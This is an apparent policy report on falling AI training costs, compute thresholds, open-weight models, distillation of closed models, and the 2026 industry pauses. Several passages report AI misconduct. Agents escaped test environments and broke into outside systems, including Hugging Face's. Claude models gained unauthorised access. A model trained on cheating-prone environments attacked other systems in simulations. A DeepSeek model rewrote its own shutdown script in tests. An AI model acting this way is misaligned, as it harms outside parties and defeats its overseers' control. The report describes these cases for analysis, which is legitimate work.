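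The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for large runs are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. But a second experiment also found slow progress at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two savings overlapped, so using both cut it by a factor of roughly 15 over six years, or about 1.57 per year.

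Patel and Han think recent model research was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, which otherwise tend to become unstable or run out of memory. A small group gets little from that, but it can benefit from better data. Patel and Han did not test training on text written by other models, which may be the cheapest way for a small group to catch up.

### What happens to a fixed compute limit

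Governments have often used training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in 2025 (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). These rules place extra duties on developers, while some treaty drafts would forbid training above a limit. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, models that either kind of rule was meant to cover can be trained below its threshold.

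Suppose a government bans training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more because it thinks the models they produce are too dangerous. If the compute needed to build a given capability halves every *h* months, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months. With *h* = 8, the compute needed falls tenfold in 8 × log₂10, or about 27, months. A developer could then legally use 10^25 FLOP to build a model as capable as those the ban was meant to prevent. A developer who used just under 10^26 FLOP could build a model that would have taken almost 10^27 FLOP when the ban began.

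The table shows how quickly the limit would have to fall to keep blocking the same capability. The last two columns extend each estimate at a constant rate, which is a large assumption.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Limit needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, runs up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 times | 5 years | 2.6 × 10^25 |
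| Gundlach and colleagues | Published methods, extrapolated to larger runs | 2.1 times | 37 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 27 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 times | 12 months | 10^23 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, best guess | 20 times | 9 months | 1.3 × 10^22 |

At the eight-month rate, a regulator would have to cut the limit by about 65% every year, and at Epoch AI's rate by 90%. After three years, one limit would be more than 40 times the other. The higher limit might allow dangerous models, and the lower one would ban many harmless ones. The regulator would also be working from old data, because researchers can estimate the rate only after developers have trained the models.

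The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to keep the Act's criteria up to date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, also allows its limit to change. The proposed starting limit is 10^24 FLOP, which is already below the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek's R1 model took to train.

A training limit also misses compute that developers use elsewhere. Further training on a narrow task usually takes less than 1% of the pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and a distilled model may stay under the limit even if the model it learned from exceeded it. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it run for longer. A rule could count further training, and perhaps the compute that went into the larger model. The extra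 compute used to run a finished model would need a different rule, and *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a rule based on detecting large amounts of compute in use would also weaken as efficiency improves.

A regulator cannot keep lowering the limit on compute forever. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that inspectors can watch large data centres but would struggle to watch every small group of chips. If a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably be useless. He therefore thinks a government that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would also need to restrict some research.

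### Who reaches the old frontier, and who moves on

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given amount of money buys more performance, which benefits the richest developers too. In their example, a large company, a middling one and an individual each have a fixed training budget. The large company reaches a new capability first, followed by the middling company and then the individual, but by the time the others reach it, the large company has moved well beyond it.

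*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for rising spending and 3 for better algorithms. Together, these multiply a frontier developer's effective compute by about 11 a year. If a developer's spending stays the same, its effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, a year. At that rate, a developer that starts with a thousandth of the leader's effective compute needs about 4.6 years to match the leader's present level. By then, the leader's effective compute has grown almost 70,000-fold.

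A small developer can keep falling further behind and still gain access to something dangerous. If one capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, when a developer reaches that level matters much more than its position in the race. Access effects are also stronger where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them since then has brought hardly any advantage.

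Developers do not all benefit equally from new methods. OpenAI published its methods for GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think new methods now spread mostly when staff change jobs or two companies make the same discovery.

These effects give governments some time. Large developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, so Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising a few companies can deal with the most severe risks for a while. A halt that covered only those companies would stop the performance effect for them, but the access effect would continue for everyone else.

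### What a training run costs

Published costs often look comparable when they are not. Pilz and colleagues cite the GPT-3 and GPT-4 figures below, and the DeepSeek figure comes from the company's own technical report on its V3 model.

| Model | Cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | At least $4.6 million | Staff, data and experiments; it is an outside estimate of what the compute would cost to rent |
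| A GPT-3 equivalent by Mosaic, 2022 | About a tenth of GPT-3's cost | The research that had already shown the approach would work; the figure is the company's claim |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Up to $100 million | Any breakdown of what the money bought |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | $5.6 million | Earlier research and test runs, staff, and the price of buying the chips, since it assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour |

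Experiments can cost far more than the final training run. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, most of it on work other than the final training runs of the models it released. A later developer that can read about the successful methods skips many of these experiments. The cost of the final run is therefore a better estimate of a later developer's total cost than of the first company's.

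The DeepSeek figures give a rough estimate of what a larger run would cost. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and if V3's cost covered most of R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP, each 10^24 FLOP cost about $1.4 million. At that price, 10^26 FLOP would cost around $140 million. Hundreds of companies and most governments could afford this, provided they can get the chips and the engineers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP.

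If the compute needed falls 2.8 times a year and chips become 1.4 times cheaper, the same capability would cost about $9 million after two years. If the compute needed falls 10 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would cost about $700,000, which a small start-up could pay. But Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress in small runs, so the second figure is probably too low.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

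The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. They turned out to need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make, so only states have built them. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Out of millions of people, a few would have wanted to destroy a city, and no police force could have watched everyone.

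Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world moves away from its present condition, in which states have a limited ability to stop individuals from doing secret harm, countries have a limited ability to solve global problems together, and people have a wide variety of motives. Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

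Yudkowsky made a similar point with a joke he called "Moore's law of mad science", after the trend of steadily improving computer chips. He said that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Nobody has measured such a trend, but the formula for several developers illustrates the idea. If each of *N* people or groups has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^*N*. This is about 1% when *N* is 10 and 63% when *N* is 1,000. If an AI system is itself misaligned, carelessness would be enough to cause a catastrophe, even without bad intentions.

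The falling cost of existing AI supports only the claim in this argument that more people can obtain a capability once somebody has it. It isn't evidence that any AI capability is a black ball, or that defences will fail to improve as more people get access. Both the hypothesis and the joke also assume that the requirements keep falling, which may depend on the companies that a halt would stop.

### Would costs keep falling during a halt?

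Large training runs seem to contribute to algorithmic progress. If the best methods work well only at large scale, developers who cannot run large experiments may never discover them. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, described many ideas that look good in small runs but fail in large ones. Other ideas may look bad in small runs but work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

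*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that model, capability is the product of algorithmic quality *A* and training compute *T* as long as *A* is smaller than *T*. If *T* stops growing, *A* eventually overtakes it, and capability then stays at *T*² however much the algorithms improve.

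The same paper gives a reason for doubt, which is that researchers who face a fixed amount of compute may work on making better use of small runs, as academics already do. A halt could therefore slow the methods that need huge data centres while encouraging the ones most useful to small groups. Better data can also make a given capability cheaper to build. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that AI systems could do much of the work of improving data by automatically testing one data set after another.

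A halt on large runs would also leave today's methods available, and developers have not yet made full use of all of them. The slowest estimate in the table, 1.57 times a year, may be closest to what small-scale research can achieve with public methods. Even at that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 after five years. Unless the halt also restricted research, its limit would probably have to fall tenfold within years rather than decades.

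Another objection is that the first dangerous system may need far more compute than a small group can get. Suppose it takes 10^28 FLOP, and a group can afford 10^24, which costs about $1.4 million at DeepSeek's prices. The cost must then fall by a factor of 10,000 before the group can build the system. Counting both cheaper chips and better methods, that takes about three and a half years at Epoch AI's rate, between six and seven at the eight-month rate, and nearly twelve at the rate Patel and Han measured. If the system needs 10^30 FLOP, each of these periods is 50% longer.

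These delays are useful, and they are the best reason to think that the danger will come from large developers for some time. But that reasoning depends on the danger lying in general-purpose models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. Limits on large training runs would not cover tools of this kind, which Pilz and colleagues warn could help people design biological weapons.

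The delays also affect only people who have to train the model themselves. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but that someone who has the weights can run it on a cluster of a few GPUs.

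## Open-weight models and development outside the leading companies

When a company publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. A company that serves a model only from its own computers can shut it down at any time. Once the weights are public, the company can take down its download page but cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded. Those people can share the weights or train the model further, even if the company closes.

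According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Anthropic screens what people ask its closed models and can shut down accounts, but downloaded models have no such filters.

Licences give publishers little control over a model once its weights are public. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify, sell and redistribute its models. Other publishers add conditions, but Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, that courts have mostly not tested them. Lambert defines an open-source model as one released with its training data and code as well as its weights. Most of the strongest open-weight models come without the data and code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

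### What small groups can build from published weights

The simplest way to change a published model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version of DeepSeek's R1 that avoids politically sensitive content. Many of the Chinese laboratories that rushed to produce language models after ChatGPT started from Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of several derived from the same original, which takes almost no compute. They can also write the software that turns a model into an agent.

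Distillation can add abilities that the downloaded model lacks. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on just 37 worked examples from a stronger one. On 44 unfamiliar tasks, a judge accepted the teacher's work on 20, and the student's on 9 in one attempt and 11 in another. The student's performance was sensitive to the limit on its reasoning. On a separate set of 18 tasks, it succeeded 44% of the time with a limit of 1,500 characters and 17% of the time with 3,000.

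A model can learn from another company's model. In *ActionOPD* (2026), two of Alibaba's small Qwen models learned from a DeepSeek model and from a larger Qwen model. After 100 training steps, they had gained 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points on average across four tests of using tools, and those taught by the stronger model did better.

*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) let a model with 9 billion weights consult a stronger model during training, then tested it without that help. On programming and command-line tests, the model scored 30.3, and a larger open model of the same generation scored 30.6. On the main test, removing the distillation step lowered the score by 12.3 points, so the advice taught the model little by itself.

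A small open model can match the best closed models on a narrow job. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) used five closed models to score 10,000 documents on which sentences would hold readers' attention, which took about 50,000 calls to the companies' services. An open model with 8 billion weights, trained on those scores, then matched the strongest of the five at a few hundredths of a cent per document.

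None of these student models came near the frontier in general ability, and every one began with weights that a much richer organisation had trained. The largest published models are harder to work on. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, takes up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per weight, far more than a single chip can hold in memory.

Training a new model from scratch is harder than improving an existing one, even for the companies that publish the best open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, both of which publish open-weight models. If the companies that publish open-weight models stopped releasing them, small groups could keep improving the last ones released, but they would have no stronger model to start from.

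Those improvements still matter for safety. A publisher that judges a model safe at release is considering what people can do with it using the methods available then. Someone may find a better way to train it a year later, and the publisher cannot then withdraw the weights.

### Learning from closed models through their public services

Developers can also distil a model without access to its weights. They send it questions through its public service, save the replies and train their own model on them. The most useful replies include the reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes out before its answer.

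*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much traces add when a Llama model with 3 billion weights is trained on output from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the model got 0.8% right before this training. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.4%, and adding the traces raised it to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, which is much harder, questions and answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11%, and adding the traces raised it only to between 12% and 16%, so a weak model seems to learn mostly what is already within its reach.

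Large companies now accuse one another of doing this on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them. The daily averages below are those figures divided by the number of days they cover.

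| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

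If each exchange cost ten cents, which is a guess, a paying customer would have spent about $15 million on Alibaba's total number of exchanges. That is far more than a small group could afford, though a large company could easily afford it.

The counts measure how much these companies used Claude, but not how much their models learned from it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers the replies. It found that Moonshot had saved at least some of these exchanges for training. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, treats Anthropic's earlier counts as unverified allegations. It adds that benchmark scores alone cannot distinguish gains due to distillation from those due to China's own engineering progress.

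The American government has gone further. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Some of its details are wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both were released after that period, and R1 came out in January 2025.

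The agencies also accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. When American officials accused Moonshot of distillation in July, researchers said there was no evidence for it, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Anthropic's September figures do support the claim that Moonshot used Claude heavily, though they mostly concern Opus models.

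According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has said that web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not add such data on purpose. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted him in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well, saying it had bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude.

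### How far copying can go

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gave no figures. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a 2026 post by a researcher at the American company Zyphra, which also distils other companies' models, is more sceptical. It argues that the copied data mostly gives a model a start, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check and training strengthens whatever worked. That stage needs its own compute. The post also suggests that Chinese experts could write the starting data instead, at a higher price.

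If the sceptics are right, cutting off distillation would slow followers without stopping them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) still think distillation deserves particular attention, because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is easier to fix than other sources of American help, such as smuggled chips or espionage.

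Companies have several defences against distillation. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation led Google to hide Gemini's traces too. Summaries weaken distillation but do not prevent it, since *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned something from them. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), rewriting a teacher's traces after it had produced them reduced how much two small open models learned. Telling the teacher to write obscurely had almost no effect, as students stayed within 3% of their usual accuracy.

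Copiers blocked by one company's defences can also turn to another company's models. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because of its safeguards, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to the best model of another American company. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Withholding a model from the public is therefore probably the strongest protection against this kind of copying, though it does not protect against theft of the weights.

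Developers can also learn legally from published models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model itself but used text written by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for the early fine-tuning. Even if every American company kept copiers off its services, less advanced developers could still learn from the best open-weight models, which are only months behind the closed ones.

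### Who publishes strong models, and why

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. The four 2026 releases in Lambert's timeline are three GLM models from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot. Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi also publish weights. As scaling01 noted, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and the stronger Fable 5 on 12, though Moonshot chose the benchmarks. American publishers of open weights include OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and the nonprofit Ai2.

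Companies can profit from giving a model away. Lambert describes companies that make one product cheap to sell another that goes with it. Nvidia fits this description, since cheap models increase demand for its chips and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Moonshot can still earn money from Kimi K3 because the model's licence requires large companies that run it for others to make a separate agreement once they pass $20 million.

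王, 黄 and 钟, researchers at the state think tank CCID, urged the Chinese government to encourage companies to build on open models and expand abroad together. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers already build products on Chinese models. Lambert, who helped build Ai2's models, argues for open models on scientific grounds, saying that researchers need models they can open up and study.

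Publishers have sometimes held models back. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, and in July 2025 it postponed its gpt-oss models to run more safety tests before publishing them in August. The most developed policy from a leading Chinese publisher dates from 3 December 2026. DeepSeek said that day that it would keep publishing weights but would approve them separately from its hosted service (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

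DeepSeek compares each new model with others in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. After ordinary checks, it may publish a model weaker than the best open-weight one. A model at or above that level needs approval from an internal ethics committee. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek will also consider releasing such a model in stages. If a model matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish it only with a documented safety margin. The company judges the test results itself and has not announced that any model has failed.

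Other companies' releases could weaken the rule, because the level at which DeepSeek needs its committee's approval rises each time one of them publishes a stronger model. A publisher can reason that its release adds little danger because an equally capable model is already public, and if several publishers reason this way, they could raise the level together.

### Evidence on the risks and benefits of release

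A company's filters run on its own servers, so anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without them. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek's policy is to run tests without filters on every model it plans to publish, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. In an outside evaluation in November, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and in 12% with them. The result covers one model in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

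Anthropic argued in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if governments restrict open ones, while Nvidia gains when open models spread. A Chinese technical standards body warned that publishing a model passes its weaknesses on to the applications built on it, according to tech360.tv. Shutting down the original publisher would leave those weaknesses in all of the applications, and nobody has a full list of them and who built them.

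There is good evidence that openness helps research. Most of the experiments with small student models described above depended on published weights, including the test of defences against distillation, which used Qwen and Llama models to do the copying. There is much less evidence that openness helps defenders more than attackers. DeepSeek argues that people can adapt open models to their own defences and so avoid relying on a single closed system, but it has not measured the effect.

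Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gives this some support, because a government order could not have cut off everyone using a downloaded model at once. But publishing weights spreads the use of AI much more widely than the ability to build it. Only organisations with large amounts of compute can train the next strong model, and each decides whether to publish its own. If DeepSeek applies its policy strictly, it will be least likely to release the models that matter most for the balance of power.

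## Whether one company's shutdown leads others to stop

A developer that pauses alone gains at most as much time as its lead over its rivals, and the models that others have published stay in circulation regardless. A pause that other developers copy can last much longer. In the second half of 2026, two leading companies held back part of their work while their rivals watched, which gives some evidence on whether other developers would copy a pause.

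### Why rivals might follow, and why they might not

A company that stops has often found a fault in its model, and if it publishes the evidence, its rivals can check their own models for the same fault. An accident can prompt the same checks without anyone arguing for them, since engineers elsewhere will wonder whether their own systems would have done the same. Staff can also help spread a shutdown, because they have friends at other companies and can threaten to leave. Journalists and voters may ask why one company is still training models that another thought too dangerous, and legislators may make the first company's practice a rule for all.

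Rivals also have reasons to carry on. A company that pauses development can usually keep selling its existing products, but its customers will start to leave once rivals offer something better. Rivals may suspect that the company wants everyone to slow down so that it can keep its lead or have time to catch up. They may also decide that the accident came from one firm's carelessness and has nothing to do with them.

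American antitrust law is a further obstacle because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. A company may stop on its own, but companies that jointly promise to stop could be taken to court. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The table lists the main episodes of 2026. No company halted its whole programme in any of them.

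| Date | Event | What companies stopped | For how long | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Five notable releases from 31 July to 14 August |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing as a direct result | – | The same five releases |
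| 30 July | Anthropic reports incidents of its own | Anthropic: its riskier reinforcement learning, and some security tests | Several weeks | The same five releases |
| 12 September | The heads of four developers back slower development | Nothing that day | – | DeepSeek released a new model that week |
| 28–29 September | OpenAI is reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; six companies sign a White House accord | OpenAI: one release | Until a successor came out in mid-November | No Chinese company signed the accord |
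| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | DeepSeek adopted stricter rules for publishing weights on 3 December |

### The Hugging Face incident and two partial pauses

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what the company stopped. OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and then cleared each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When the paper came out on 18 August, the company's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra,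 an unreleased model that may have critical hacking ability.

OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause.

Anthropic also paused some of its work, although four days before OpenAI's announcement it had published a report arguing that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had stopped outside security tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and shut down the riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which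 a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the time it published this.

According to Anthropic, OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in in July prompted it to investigate its own records. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it paused because of those cases. It was therefore responding to news of an accident rather than to OpenAI's decision to stop, and it would have received that news even if OpenAI had continued all its training runs.

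*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies also pointed to a similar cause, reinforcement learning environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations based partly on the OpenAI incident, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment gives rivals a reason to check their own training, but a company that believes its environments don't reward cheating could conclude that it need not stop.

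A company's pause cannot lead others to stop if they don't hear about it. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing most new features. Its rivals might have learned something from this in the spring, but Anthropic did not describe it in detail until the end of August.

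Pressure from staff probably contributed to OpenAI's pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without it. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or alignment.

By 2 September, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed pauses, although Meta had disclosed a testing incident. The commentator M.G. Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. But no rule stopped AI developers from moving ahead of a competitor that had paused. OpenAI's new monitoring alone used about 20% as much compute as the work it monitored, and a competitor without such monitoring could use that compute for research.

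Chinese developers kept releasing models. *70天超10款模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists ten releases between 1 June and 14 August. Five came after OpenAI's disclosure: a video model from ByteDance, two DeepSeek updates, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The developers had probably done most of the training before 21 July, so the dates do not show that they considered the incident and dismissed it, but there is no sign in the dates that they hesitated either. The analyst Poe Zhao told Business Standard (2026) that China now seemed to have "a repeatable system" for producing models close to the frontier. If so, a pause by one Chinese company would have the same limited effect as a pause by one American company.

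### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI company employees published a week after OpenAI's disclosure, gathered 1,386 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for government help but did not call on any company to stop.

John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In game theory, this means everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A researcher at one company may privately favour slowing down but assume that rivals' researchers do not. Signing together removes that assumption. This matters most when each side would stop if it trusted the others to stop. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever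 warned that the plan would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, and Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited it with the companies' pauses. It probably had little influence on the decision to pause. OpenAI began restricting its models immediately after the break-in, and only about a day after the statement came out, Axios reported Altman's remark that the incident had forced a training pause. The statement may have done more to encourage the companies to publicise their pauses and to describe them as pacing.

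Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. The companies had so far made ad hoc decisions, and he wanted slowdowns to be "predictable, verifiable" and to cover the whole frontier.

### Four chief executives and a dare

On Saturday 12 September, the heads of four leading developers endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had not joined that summer's industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m.

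Agreement spread quickly among the companies, which had several motives for it. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, members of Congress were demanding action before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

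No company stopped training that day. Amodei took only one step without waiting for others, promising outside evaluators access like an employee's. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News. OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026, which also came out that day, could have been expensive. However, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors later that month, so the delay did not mean going without new money.

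In China, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash that same week. It narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, according to *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026). Three days after the chief executives' statements, *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) described Chinese companies pressing ahead with open-source tools and large-scale deployment. Some Chinese experts believed that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't shared the aim of containing China, according to *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

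Late that Saturday night, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that their failure to do so would show that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules for their own benefit.

Critics who want more regulation than Sacks does had a similar suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. Under them, the government would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Meanwhile, Anthropic, which Karpf thought was winning the race, went ahead with its stock market listing. Karpf also doubts that evaluators working in a company's offices can stay independent without a government behind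 them. Bank supervisors have that backing, whereas the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before its 2001 collapse, depended on its client.

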